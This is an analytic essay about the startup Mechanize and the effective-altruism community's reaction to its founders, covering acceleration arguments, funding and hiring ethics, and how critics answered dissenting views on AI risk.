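The founders also claim that humanity does not really choose its technologies. In *The future of AI is already written*, they compare civilisation to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. As evidence, they cite inventions that several people made at almost the same time. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way to make aluminium in 1886 on different sides of the Atlantic. The founders also point out that Cortés found irrigation, cities on rectangular grids, currency and tax collectors among the Aztecs, although Aztec and Spanish societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years.

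Many governments have restricted nuclear power and human cloning, which look like exceptions. The founders answer that nuclear power has good substitutes, and that cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country much advantage. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop them. The founders expect advanced AI to be even harder to give up, because a country that rejects it would quickly fall behind.

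*Technocalvinism*, by Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI startup Workshop Labs, disputes this history. Drago notes that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used carts, and that governments and investors supported renewable energy for years before it could compete with coal. The founders could say that neither case involved a technology with overwhelming advantages and no substitute. But Drago objects that they could then explain away any failure to adopt a technology by saying its advantages were too small. The founders make much the same complaint about Yudkowsky's theory, and it applies to their own argument too.

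Mechanize's founders admit that people can delay full automation, even if they can't prevent it. Their case for acceleration depends on this, because the benefits they describe come from automation arriving sooner. They therefore can't use determinism to answer someone who accepts that full automation will come but wants it to come later. If Mechanize is as replaceable as Bell, whose rival Gray filed his own telephone design on the same day, then speeding up its work does little harm and saves hardly anyone.

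By Bostrom's figures, a small firm that brings AI forward by one day might save about 170,000 lives, but an extra extinction risk of 0.002 percentage points would cancel the gain. The benefit and the break-even risk both shrink in proportion to the time gained, so a small firm's choice is right or wrong for the same reasons as a large one's.

Another objection is that how a change happens can matter as much as the outcome. *Water Above the Ocean* also accepts technological determinism, and argues that Britain was always going to lose its empire. But Canada became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India hundreds of thousands of people died and millions lost their homes. Similarly, faster automation would leave voters and governments less time to prepare. The paper accepts that delay has downsides, and supports spreading life-saving technologies such as self-driving cars sooner.

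Kulveit argues in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that humanity is not very good at coordinating but may be getting better, and that a civilisation able to act deliberately could choose its path. The founders' examples come from a world without that ability, so they cannot rule this out. But the founders do not need to rule it out if AI arrives before humanity learns to cooperate that well.

Drago thinks that the order in which technologies arrive matters most for jobs. He wants developers to build AI that makes people more productive before others build AI that replaces them. The founders reply that a better vacuum cleaner still needs a person in every room, while a factory can turn out a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. That is a good reason to expect AI to replace workers eventually. But Drago is concerned with the period before that, when people still earn wages and can pay for tools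 that keep them employed. If automation first takes away much of their income, a market for those tools may never develop.

### Sevilla's milder position

Jaime Sevilla also supported faster development on balance when he listed his beliefs about AI risk on Twitter in April 2025, but he accepted much less of the founders' argument. He expected almost full automation of society by about 2045, with very significant benefits by 2030. He put the chance that AI would be net bad for humans at 15%. He worried less about a violent takeover than about concentrated power and people gradually losing influence as AI systems ran more of the world.

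Sevilla is less confident than the founders that developers can correct misalignment, and wrote that robust alignment was unlikely. He mostly agrees with them about the harms of delay. He wrote that whether explosive growth comes in ten years or twenty might make a big difference to the health of his older relatives, and that he would not endanger his family and the current generation for a small decrease in the chance of AI going extremely badly in the long term. But he added that it was not his place to make such a decision alone. The founders have less reason to hold back in this way, because they treat one firm's choice as nearly irrelevant to the outcome.

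Sevilla's 15% includes outcomes that people would survive, so it cannot go directly into the calculation above. Still, it is 20 times the first break-even figure. If the whole 15% were a risk of everyone dying, a year's delay would break even by removing a twentieth of it. Sevilla can support faster development if he thinks that delay would reduce the risk by less than this, or that it would make concentrated power more likely. He opposes export controls and wants many groups to develop AI for ordinary purposes, partly because he fears that governments will otherwise treat it as a military technology and restrict it to a few groups.

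This is a reasonable worry about one way of slowing AI down, but there are other ways. According to Axios, the proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040 would also spread power across more companies and countries. Sevilla's concern about power also gives him a reason to be wary of Mechanize. Workers have influence partly because employers and governments need them, and Mechanize is trying to end that need by automating all labour.

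## When disagreement was called disloyalty: the response to Mechanize

On 17 April 2025, Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett announced Mechanize, a company that would help AI take over all human work. It would build simulated workplaces where AI agents could practise whole jobs, including coordinating with other people and handling long projects without clear criteria for success. *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) called the market "absurdly large", since the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year. The company's backers include Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub; Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe; the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel; and Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher at Anthropic.

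Epoch reposted the announcement on X and wished its departing staff good luck. Many other people were angry. In *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, Dyos (2025) reported for Fortune that Holly Elmore told Besiroglu "You are a traitor". Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. Another X user took the news as near confirmation that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into work on frontier AI.

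The press was more interested in jobs. Besiroglu told TechCrunch that wages would rise in roles that AI could not perform, and that people also have other income, such as rents, dividends and welfare payments. His first answer applies to an economy that is only partly automated. If Mechanize reached its goal, no such roles would remain, and people would depend entirely on the other income.

On the EA Forum, one early post warned of "another situation like Anthropic", in which people with ties to effective altruism start a company that ends up making AI more capable. Its author asked the three founders to explain in detail why they thought the risk was low, proposed a public debate, and urged readers not to attack them personally. An Anthropic employee replied that the comparison was poor because Anthropic's founders had explicitly wanted to make AI go well, whereas Mechanize mostly made no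 altruistic claims. Another commenter doubted that more discussion would change much, because the founders had been arguing about AI safety for years.

Calling someone a traitor implies that they owed loyalty to somebody. Critics of Mechanize made three complaints, often together: that the founders were wrong about AI and so were doing harm, that they had broken a commitment, and that they had used resources which donors gave for another purpose. A person can be badly wrong without betraying anyone. One forum member pointed out that someone working to slow AI down could also betray the community if they broke a promise in doing so, and suspected that most of the anger was about which side the founders were on.

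### What Mechanize has built and sold

Whether the founders are wrong depends mainly on the arguments about acceleration, but also on what their company does. Mechanize sells environments for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. According to Mechanize's home page in May 2026, its customers are the leading AI laboratories. It does not train models itself and has no plans for consumer products. It is focusing on software engineering, though its long-term goal is still to automate all valuable work.

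Mechanize describes how it makes a task on its page for prospective employees. An engineer looks for something important that the best current models cannot do, and writes instructions for a piece of work that requires it. The engineer then builds an automatic grader, usually a combination of ordinary software tests and a second AI model that checks the work against a list of criteria. The tests are reliable but only work if the instructions are very prescriptive. The AI grader is more flexible but may give the same work different scores.

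Most of the effort goes into checking the grader. In one example from Mechanize, a model had to push its code to the main branch of a project, the official copy. It made its own copy of the project and pushed the code there instead, so it scored zero however good the code was. The company does not want failures like this because they come from ambiguous instructions, and a laboratory learns nothing about the model's ability from them.

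Mechanize likes to find models that make important design decisions alone when they should have asked the people they were working for. Some safety researchers would also be glad to see models trained out of that habit. But an agent that asks when it should is much more useful to an employer, and so can more easily replace a worker. The same training can make a model more obedient and more capable, which makes it hard to sort Mechanize's products into safe and dangerous ones.

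A task takes about a week to make, so Mechanize's roughly 35 staff would produce fewer than 2,000 a year even if they did nothing else. Barnett has said that the company prefers a few very realistic environments to the large volumes that bigger firms sell, according to TechBriefly's *Scale AI expands into RL environments for AI agents* (2025). It offered engineers salaries of up to $500,000. Unnamed sources said that Mechanize was already working with Anthropic, but both companies declined to comment, so its customers remain unconfirmed.

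The choice of software engineering made some critics angrier. At the launch, the founders had bet on ordinary labour and against "geniuses in a data center". One of the company's investors had defended it on the forum on similar grounds, saying it was less worrying than what Amodei and Altman seemed to be pushing for. But programming is a large part of AI research, so better coding agents also help to build such "geniuses". Another user later asked the investor what they thought now that the company was making products useful for both. A critic called the new focus even less defensible than the original plan.

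Barnett answered that programming is a large and growing share of what employers spend on office work, so it is a natural place to start automating. He thought a software intelligence explosion unlikely, but said he would expect the company's work to do good even if one were coming. His reply is consistent with everything he had written at Epoch. It will not reassure people who think such an explosion is likely, and they objected more strongly to the product than to the announcement.

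In 2025, some forum members wondered why anyone was worried. One wrote that startups with enormous ambitions appear all the time and usually fail, but Mechanize has not failed so far. In April 2026 it raised $9.1 million at a $500 million valuation, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*, so the new investors received less than 2% of the company. In early August, Business Insider reported that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion.

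Infobae's *Google negocia un acuerdo de USD 1.500 millones con Mechanize* (2026) reports that Google would hire some of Mechanize's staff and take a non-exclusive licence to its technology, rather than buy the company outright. Mechanize would remain free to license the technology to others. Google had made similar arrangements with the startups Windsurf and Character AI. Four people with knowledge of the negotiations said the talks were continuing and the details could change.

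A price of $1.5 billion would be hard to reconcile with the idea that Mechanize makes no difference. But the price would reflect the company's value to Google, which wants to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in coding (Dina, 2026, *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*). Google might gain a great deal while the date at which AI can automate most work hardly moves. That date could also move by more than Google's gain suggests if rivals respond by spending more.

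### Whether the founders broke a commitment

No critic on the forum quoted a promise by any of the three founders to avoid speeding up AI, and Epoch's founding announcement did not contain one. Barnett had publicly argued against the case for AI risk for years, and Besiroglu and Erdil had discussed their views on podcasts. One forum member listened to three of these and concluded that the founders rejected the basic claims of AI safety and did not identify with the community. The listener thought that by the last hour of Barnett's debate with Erdil, the two were close to openly mocking the traditional arguments.

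Critics had a better case that there was an implied commitment. Epoch asked for donations on the EA Forum in early 2023 and was still advertising jobs there in December 2024, without saying that its staff might want AI to come faster. A reader could reasonably have assumed that the staff shared the forum's usual worries. The commenter who raised this saw no good reason to hold Mechanize's three founders responsible for how Epoch had presented itself. That seems right for Barnett and Erdil. Besiroglu was more responsible because he co-founded Epoch and helped run it, though an impression that donors formed themselves is not the same as a promise from him.

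Another commenter asked whether people who benefit from AI safety funding and connections should avoid acting alone in ways that most informed members consider harmful. The idea has some logic, because one person's mistake can be enough to cause the harm. Suppose 20 people could each start a certain harmful company, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be good. If they judge independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them goes ahead (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>), even if all of them are careful and sincere.

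The calculation does not show who should have to hold back. If the majority is wrong, deferring to it prevents something good. The rule would also bind only people who care what the community thinks, while firms such as Scale AI and Surge, which compete with Mechanize, would carry on. The commenter did not consider the duty absolute, and thought outsiders knew too little to say whether anyone had violated it. On this view, the founders may have come close to the limit of what was acceptable, but defensibly, since they had never overstated how much they agreed with the community.

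People outside the community would find much of this strange. One forum member observed that most companies do not consider it a betrayal when an employee leaves, even for a direct competitor. The member thought that effective altruism draws a strong boundary around the whole movement but weak ones around the organisations and people in it, so changing jobs can look like defection. But the comparison leaves out donors, because a nonprofit pays its staff with money donated for a purpose, while an ordinary company pays them from what it earns.

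The timing of the departures raises a narrower concern. Barnett had already left Epoch when the company launched, but Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for "another month or so", according to Dyos. During those weeks they would be working for a forecasting group while preparing a business with a stake in the forecasts, though this was public by then. The concern would be more serious if the three had already been planning the company when Erdil and Barnett published their essay on broad automation earlier that year, because readers might have wanted to know that the two intended to base their careers on its conclusion. Nobody has shown that they had such plans at the time, and such plans wouldn't affect whether the essay's arguments are sound.

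### Money and property given for another purpose

Open Philanthropy paid for much of Epoch's work. A forum member put the total at about $9 million. Open Philanthropy had filed its first grant under AI risk, but the grant was for general support, which a nonprofit may spend on any part of its mission. Because Epoch was a forecasting group, salaries for research on the economics of automation were a proper use of the money. Epoch also delivered what Open Philanthropy had paid for by publishing data and models that people on all sides of the argument use.

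One commenter made a stronger accusation, that the founders had been "basically taking openphil money to develop a startup idea". When another user asked for evidence that Open Philanthropy had funded Mechanize, the commenter conceded that it had not knowingly done so. They still thought it very likely that Epoch salaries had supported early work on the company. But they had looked for signs that the founders were doing anything closer to Mechanize's business, such as building a benchmark of office work, and found none. What remained of the accusation was that the founders had studied the economics of automation at Epoch and then started a company based on their findings.

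That is a common way to start a company, and Epoch had published those findings for anyone to use, including Mechanize's competitors. The objection must therefore be about the founders' purpose, or about something outsiders could not have obtained.

Another complaint was about Epoch itself. In February 2023 Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025, five months after Mechanize's launch. One commenter pointed out that it might therefore have been spending gifts from worried donors after its own views had changed. They compared Epoch to a progressive campaign group that moves towards the centre, and suggested that such a group might owe a refund to donors who would not have funded the new position. They acknowledged that any change at Epoch was much smaller, and that there was a good case that donors had received the research they wanted.

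Another user asked whether 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group in effective altruism, should also return donations because it had decided to concentrate on AI. If every honest change of mind required a refund, it is hard to see where refunds would end. Long grants let researchers follow the evidence instead of worrying about renewal, and because evidence about AI is changing so quickly, some of them will end up disagreeing with their funders. A funder that wants to avoid this can make shorter grants or attach conditions, but it cannot easily ask for open-ended research and then object to the conclusions.

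Epoch had already lost some trust over a dispute about its funding. In late 2024 it released FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard, unpublished mathematics problems. That December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this, and a LessWrong user brought the matter to wider attention in January 2025.

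Besiroglu replied for Epoch and apologised. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from naming OpenAI until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for permission to tell the contributors. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. It had agreed not to train on them, but only verbally, and Epoch was holding back a separate set of problems as a check.

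Epoch's failing here was much clearer than anything critics could establish about Mechanize. Contributors had worked on the benchmark without knowing a fact that might have changed their minds, and Epoch admitted that it should have told them. The dispute helps explain why people were ready to believe the worst three months later. Besiroglu was one of the people responsible for the earlier mistake, but that is not evidence that he misused anything when he left.

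Some people also suspected that Epoch's benchmarks had gone to the new company. The forum post about the launch presumed that Mechanize would use tests built at Epoch. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wondered whether it would have had to pay for them. Another commenter later linked to a tweet that they said implied Mechanize had bought intellectual property from Epoch. None of them gave a price or said what the property was, and neither the announcement nor the company's home page mentions a purchase, so the transfer and the payment remain allegations.

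If there was a sale, the important questions would be whether the price was fair and who agreed to it, since one of the buyers had helped run Epoch. Epoch would have received money for its mission, though some donors would dislike having paid for something an acceleration company could use. FrontierMath's original problems are unlikely to have been sold, because OpenAI had commissioned and owned them. Mechanize's later products do not look much like old benchmarks either. Its engineers design each task around the weaknesses of current models, so a test from 2024 would probably have been of little use by 2026.

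Benchmarks may help AI companies even if nobody transfers them. One critic held Open Philanthropy partly responsible for funding groups that build tests from tasks people do better than AI, because laboratories then work to raise their scores. The critic's example was FrontierMath, which fits the criticism poorly because OpenAI itself paid for it, but the general point is sound. A good test of what AI cannot yet do is as useful to engineers trying to improve AI as it is to policy-makers worried about it. Epoch had always done this kind of work in public, and funders who thought it too useful to the laboratories had reason to object long before Mechanize existed.

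### Hiring people who might leave to speed AI up

The day after the launch, the argument on the forum had turned to how organisations like Epoch should hire. One critic of the founders called their departure "a massive burning of the commons". The critic argued that forecasting groups need people with different opinions to counter bias, and outsiders who share information with them freely. Both are harder to get if sceptical staff may use what they learn to found a company that speeds up AI. A funder worried about extinction would also have less reason to support such a group, so the decision might hurt the colleagues who stayed.

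The critic thought that employers should consider what people might do after they leave, because a job gives them skills, contacts and a reputation. The critic would still have been happy to see someone with opposite views in the job if that person was honest, wise and responsible. But it is not obvious how an employer would recognise a responsible person. The founders believe that delay leads to deaths, which would make starting Mechanize the responsible thing to do. An interviewer who thinks this belief is mistaken would be tempted to count it as evidence of poor judgement.

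Another forum member replied that forecasting suffers if an organisation hires only people who are committed to short timelines. One of Mechanize's founders thought that AGI was 30 to 40 years away, which the commenter found refreshing from somebody in a field preoccupied with its arrival. On this argument, screening forecasters for approved opinions biases their forecasts, and an organisation that wants to avoid this bias has to accept that people with different beliefs will also act differently.

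The bias can arise even if nobody changes their mind or asks applicants what they believe. Suppose 100 good forecasters might apply for jobs. Half put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% and half at 20%, so the average is 10.5%. If a rule against founding AI companies after leaving the job deters 30 of the less worried half and none of the others, the average among the rest rises to 14.6%. A reader who takes the group's average as an expert estimate will then see a higher risk solely because of the rule.

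A third commenter thought the choice was less stark. Some people expect AGI to take decades but consider it very dangerous, and others are unsure when it will come but do not want to hurry it. The commenter thought the risk of extinction was low, but at least one in a thousand, and considered even that a reason against acceleration. An organisation could therefore avoid likely founders of AI companies and still hire people with a wide range of timelines. It would have a narrower range of views on whether AI will be good or bad, because people who are confident that AI will go well have the least reason to accept such a rule. That loss might be tolerable for Epoch, which mostly forecasts when and how fast AI will improve, but views about danger still influence which questions researchers ask and which results they check twice.

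### Free belief with limits on conduct

The critic proposed a middle way in a text that ChatGPT wrote and the critic read in full and endorsed. An organisation would hire researchers with any views on timelines, takeoff and economic effects, as long as they argued in good faith. It would also set clear rules, perhaps in contracts, against conflicts of interest such as leaving to found a company that undermines the organisation's purpose. The text compared this to journalism, where reporters can disagree about politics but all refuse bribes from the people they cover.

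The comparison supports a weaker rule than the critic wanted. A ban on bribes applies to reporters while they are reporting, but it does not stop them from leaving to work for a politician or start a business, even one their former colleagues dislike. The equivalent at a forecasting group would require staff to disclose any company they are planning and stop working on research that could help promote it. This would have addressed the worry about the timing of the broad automation essay while leaving staff free to go.

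Rules on what people do after leaving are much harder to enforce. The proposal itself acknowledged this, noting that non-compete agreements have doubtful legal standing in many places. California, where Mechanize is based, does not enforce most of them. Even where courts accept them, they protect an employer from competition, and a firm that sells training tasks does not compete with a nonprofit that publishes forecasts. A special contract would have to define acceleration. The definition might cover founding Mechanize but not taking a job at Anthropic, or it might cover both and rule out many of the jobs AI researchers want.

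The forum member who had warned about conformity asked who would sign such a contract, and thought it worse than hiring for agreement. Ordinary screening only requires applicants to hold certain views, but the contract would also require them to accept someone else's conclusion about how to act on those views. The commenter saw the same problem with relying on social disapproval instead. The founders already knew that many people would object, so only a stronger norm would have stopped them, and that would also discourage independent-minded people from joining the organisation.

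Money further weakens an already weak norm. One forum member worried that even entirely honest optimists about AI can easily find well-paid work that depends on their staying optimistic. Researchers who become more worried get fewer such offers. Over time, this could draw the less worried people out of a group that wants a balance of views, even if it hired them fairly. A rule against leaving would not solve the problem, because the people most attracted by those offers would not join.

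Other limits on conduct are easier to enforce. An employer can require staff to protect confidential information and leave behind any property they created on the job. It can also ask them to declare outside interests, and can have someone independent approve any sale to a former colleague. Funders can ask applicants what they think about acceleration and attach conditions to grants. These measures would have answered most of the questions about benchmarks, payment and timing that left critics guessing, though they would not have prevented Mechanize from existing.

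### Sevilla's defence of disagreement within Epoch

Sevilla joined the forum discussion after a commenter attributed his opinions to Epoch as a whole. He replied that his views differed from those of his employees and of the organisation, and that having a range of views mattered for Epoch's "ability to figure out what will actually happen". He said he had tried to be open as he grew more sceptical of AI risk, but he had changed his mind often and found it time-consuming to announce every update. Another user pointed out that Sevilla had made the statement under discussion that same day, and the commenter realised that an earlier one they had in mind dated only from January 2025, so neither statement was available to donors in 2022 or 2023.

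He also argued that people did not need to share his beliefs to use Epoch's work. *AI 2027* and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, two of the best-known arguments for very fast AI progress, rely heavily on Epoch's research, and Sevilla disagrees with both. This is good evidence that Epoch was not producing data to suit its director. It is less reassuring about judgements that readers cannot check as easily, such as which assumptions to put into an economic model. Having staff with different views helps with those only if they review one another's work.

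Epoch's good wishes to the founders raised a small question about its neutrality. Reposting the announcement felt like a tacit endorsement to one forum member. Employers often congratulate people who leave, and silence would have pleased critics without making Epoch any more neutral. Still, the post advertised a company with a contested aim, and Epoch could have thanked its departing staff without reposting it. A fair comparison would be how Epoch treated Hobbhahn, the co-founder who left to work on AI safety at Apollo Research. If Epoch was just as warm about that move, it was being kind to colleagues rather than taking a side.

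The hiring critic eventually suggested that somebody fund a rival to Epoch whose staff could be trusted with sensitive findings about where AI was heading. An Epoch staff member welcomed the idea of competition and listed seven groups whose work already overlapped with Epoch's, including METR, Forethought and the AI Futures Project. With several groups in the field, a strict one could promise caution to people who share secrets with it, a more open one could hire people like Barnett and Erdil, and readers could compare their forecasts. But funders would have to pay for both kinds, and after April 2025 the open kind had become harder to defend to a worried donor.

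## Whether critics answered the arguments or questioned the motives

Critics can respond to a dissenting argument by addressing its premises or evidence, or by questioning the dissenter's motives or allegiances. They can also say nothing, which is the hardest response to study because nobody records the posts that people read and chose not to answer.

Evidence about motives is sometimes relevant. Suppose an engineer says an AI system is safe, based on tests nobody else can see. An engineer with no stake might call a safe system safe 90% of the time and an unsafe one safe 20% of the time. A listener who began at even odds should then think the system is about 82% likely to be safe. If the engineer's bonus depends on the launch, those rates might be 95% and 80%, and the listener should think it only about 54% likely.

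If the engineer publishes the tests and explains the reasoning, listeners can check both, and the bonus matters much less. The bonus still gives them a reason to look for evidence the engineer left out. Motives also matter in decisions about a person, such as whether to hire, fund or confide in them. One EA Forum member made this point about Mechanize's founders in 2025. The founders might think their company is harmful and not care, they might have talked themselves into thinking it is good, or they might have come to that view honestly. Any harm would be the same in each case, but other people would have reason to treat the founders differently.

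### Hanson's critics stayed with his argument

Hanson's critics answered his arguments for years. His exchange with Yudkowsky in late 2008 was a long series of posts, with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller. When MIRI turned it into a free book in 2013, the editors placed the two men's comments after each chapter and linked to the original posts, so readers could find everyone else's comments and check MIRI's selection. The book also includes a transcript of the 2011 live debate and a summary by Kaj Sotala.

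Later replies also addressed Hanson's arguments rather than his motives. Häggström's 2013 review, Yudkowsky's partial concession of 2021 and *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* all discussed Hanson's reasoning or how AI had developed.

Yudkowsky called one of Hanson's comparisons "flabbergasting", and Hanson complained that Yudkowsky relied on concepts that hardly anyone else had tested. Both remarks were blunt, but they were about arguments. Hanson's was the closer of the two to a personal criticism, since it implied that readers should trust Yudkowsky's concepts less than other people's. But a concept's track record is evidence of how well it works, regardless of who uses it.

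### Barnett's 2023 post and the replies from MIRI

Barnett had a similar reception before he started a company. In 2023 he posted *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* on LessWrong, arguing that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic about alignment. Some people were already saying this on the grounds that GPT-4 understood human values. MIRI's researchers answered that they had always expected a powerful AI to understand our values and had worried that it would not care about them.

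Barnett accepted that answer but thought it left out a third problem, separate from understanding values and caring about them. This was the task of writing down a function that can rate any outcome as good or bad, which MIRI called value identification. If an AI understood what people want but lied about it or stayed silent, its makers would still have no such function. He cited talks and papers in which MIRI's researchers had described this task as hard. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the example of the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about.

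Anyone who asked GPT-4 would get the answer that flooding the room was bad. Barnett argued that the model's judgements were approaching those of an average person, and that developers could soon use a later model as an adequate rating function. He concluded only that one part of the problem had turned out easier than MIRI had expected, and did not claim that GPT-4 cared about the ratings.

Soares and Yudkowsky replied in the comments. Yudkowsky wrote that he had not thought since 1996 that it would be hard to get a superintelligence to model reality accurately. This answers a claim about understanding that Barnett had explicitly said he was not making. Soares said he found the argument difficult to follow and tried to reconstruct it, using the example of a woman in labour whose driver has a flat tyre. He only partly saw why GPT-4's answer to such a question should matter unless he had once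 thought that understanding ethics was the hard part, and both men agreed that he had not.

Another critic objected, more convincingly, that small errors in a goal do more damage as an AI gets better at pursuing it, so a function that matches ordinary human judgement may be good enough for cleaning a room but much too crude for running the world. Barnett answered that MIRI's early essays had not set such a high standard. In the essay he quoted, Yudkowsky worried about a wish that would get your mother out of a burning building without keeping her safe, and described the task as capturing the judgements that *you* would make. Barnett seems right about that essay, but the critic's objection was about what a safe superintelligence would need, and old essays cannot settle that.

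The exchange did not end in agreement. Many readers misunderstood the post, so Barnett added a note at the top saying what he was not claiming. If anyone's honesty was in question, it was MIRI's, since the post implied that MIRI researchers had forgotten or redescribed their earlier views. One later commenter wrote that "we" had changed "our" minds, to calm the defensive reactions in the thread.

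EA Forum readers also gave Barnett a good hearing. In April 2024 he used *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (2020), a page of short posts he had opened four years earlier, to list views that made him more optimistic about AI than most effective altruists and less keen on heavy regulation. The list reached a score of 134 from readers' up and down votes. This shows that readers welcomed a public list of his disagreements a year before Mechanize, but not how many were persuaded, because people vote for posts they find useful as well as ones they agree with.

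### Sevilla and the charge of selfishness

Sevilla received a much more personal response in April 2025, partly because he had made a personal statement. He explained on Twitter why he supported faster AI development, writing, "I selfishly care about me, my friends and family benefitting from AI." A commenter on the EA Forum, who believed Sevilla had left Epoch to join Mechanize, then wrote that he had admitted to supporting the company for selfish reasons. Sevilla said he was staying at Epoch, and the commenter apologised for the confusion and withdrew the comment.

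By then others were making the same charge. Sevilla replied that wanting his relatives to benefit from AI was different from doing his job for selfish reasons, and that he had turned down chances to join major AI laboratories because he thought Epoch's work did more good. He was frustrated that people expected him to pretend he did not put those closest to him first. Someone answered that nobody wanted him to pretend, but that people were disappointed he held those values because giving everyone's welfare equal weight is a core principle of effective altruism.

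Another member doubted that the principle goes so far. Effective altruists think most people favour those close to them too much, but few claim to love strangers as much as their own children. On this view, Sevilla had stated a feeling that many members share. One defender pointed out that people who want AI slowed down are often partly motivated by fear for their families, and that nobody calls this selfish.

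The most careful criticism was that Sevilla, as director of an influential AI organisation, perhaps had a duty like a politician's. A politician may love her mother more than other voters but should not give her more weight when voting on a law. The defender answered that nothing Epoch could do would help Sevilla's relatives in particular, because if faster AI helped them, it would also help millions of others. On this view, a politician who wants a better world for her children has no conflict of interest, but she would have one if, for example, a bill subsidised the industry they work in.

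That answer deals with most of the objection, but the critic replied that families are not a random sample of humanity. People over about 50 have more to gain from early medical advances, and someone thinking of elderly relatives may accept more risk than the average living person would. Bostrom's calculations also imply that older people should generally want an earlier launch. So love for one's parents could bias a judgement about timing, though it would favour a large group of people, most of them strangers.

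Most of the dispute was about how much future generations count. In the same Twitter discussion, Sevilla said he would not wait 100 years to reduce the chance that AI is bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knew would be dead by then. He would seriously consider waiting if it reduced the risk by a factor of 100, to 0.15%. The two reductions are almost the same, 14 percentage points and 14.85, so he probably did not mean them as exact calculations. But if only people alive today counted, even removing the whole 15% risk would not make up for letting nearly all of them die first. His willingness to consider the wait suggests that he gives some weight to people who are not yet born. Someone can reject his view of that trade-off without thinking he is more selfish than other people.

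On LessWrong, users argued about whether Sevilla cared about existential risk. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind wrote that Sevilla was sincerely motivated by reducing it, among other things, but disagreed with many colleagues about how to do so. Another user replied that Sevilla had rejected such concerns about as plainly as anybody could, since he would not endanger his family for a small reduction in long-term risk. A third user reread the original posts and found that Sevilla worried about concentrated power and about people gradually losing influence. Many in the community count the latter as an existential risk. This user also noted that everyone was arguing over 10 to 20 sentences.

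The researcher objected that people can value two things at once. Few people would give up their own lives to reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million, but that does not make them indifferent to extinction. This is a good reply to the claim that Sevilla does not care. The critic then claimed only that existential risk was not among the *main* reasons for Sevilla's work at Epoch, which is harder to refute. Someone else suggested that Epoch's staff might have no detailed theory of what their work is for, and might simply think it is good for people to be better informed about AI.

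The person who started the LessWrong discussion was interested in a wider group of people who claim to care about existential risk. Some might be insincere, some might care but invent reasons why what they already wanted to do was also good for safety, and some might have good motives but make mistakes. These cases are hard to tell apart from the outside, and the writer thought that people often cannot tell which one describes themselves. One commenter concluded that the difference hardly matters, because the sensible response in each case is to rely on the person a little less. That may be a reasonable rule for choosing collaborators, but it treats disagreement itself as the sign that something has gone wrong, so a person who is right and in the minority would lose trust too. It also doesn't help readers judge Epoch's data, which they can check without knowing Sevilla's feelings.

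### An essay about AI risk and a thread about salaries

In November 2025 Barnett and colleagues published their essay against Yudkowsky and Soares on Mechanize's own website, and other people brought it to the forums. S.K.'s running commentary on LessWrong responded to the essay's arguments. Vasco Grilo, a frequent poster on the EA Forum, shared the essay there on 27 January 2026 at the suggestion of another member, Yarrow Bouchard. His post scored 108, so the votes were favorable overall.

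Nick Laing, the first to comment on the EA Forum, found the arguments reasonable but could not trust them because the founders' business was to speed AI up. He would have taken them more seriously from researchers or philosophers with no AI company. Bouchard replied that MIRI has the opposite incentive. According to Bouchard, MIRI paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and donors would probably stop giving if they announced that extinction was very unlikely.

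The author counted the 69 comments posted by late June 2026 and gave each a single label based on its main subject. "Money and motives" includes comments that defend someone against accusations about either. "Arguments" covers the essay's reasoning and AI risk more generally. The third column leaves out the 28 comments by Grilo and Bouchard, who were responsible for the essay being there.

| Main subject | Comments | From everybody else | Average score |
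|---|---|---|---|
| Money and motives | 37 | 26 | 10.5 |
| Arguments | 21 | 11 | 4.2 |
| Terms of a bet about AI | 9 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Tone of the debate | 2 | 1 | 12.5 |

Another reader might put a few comments in different rows. About half a dozen of the comments on money also touch on an argument, including Laing's, which defends the book's evidence of strange behaviour by AI systems. But no reasonable relabelling would make arguments the main subject, because apart from Grilo and Bouchard, only four people wrote a comment that was mainly about the arguments. The scores differ partly because several of the comments on arguments came in April, when fewer people were reading.

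The thread began with suspicion of Mechanize's founders, but about two-thirds of the comments on money were mainly about pay at MIRI, particularly Yudkowsky's. Thomas Kwa, a former MIRI intern, wrote that neither Yudkowsky's salary nor Soares's was large by AI industry standards. OpenAI offered researchers in its risk-preparedness team $310,000 to $460,000 to start, plus perhaps $500,000 in shares. Barnett, by contrast, would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded. Another user pointed out that Soares had been an engineer at Microsoft and Google and could easily return to industry.

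Others thought this comparison was out of touch with ordinary life, since hardly any charity outside AI could pay interns more than $200,000 a year. One commenter argued that the real difference in earnings was between people with strong views about AI, on either side, and people with strong views about malaria or factory farming. This seems right, and it makes the comparison less useful, because money may help explain why someone works on AI without explaining much about which conclusion they reach.

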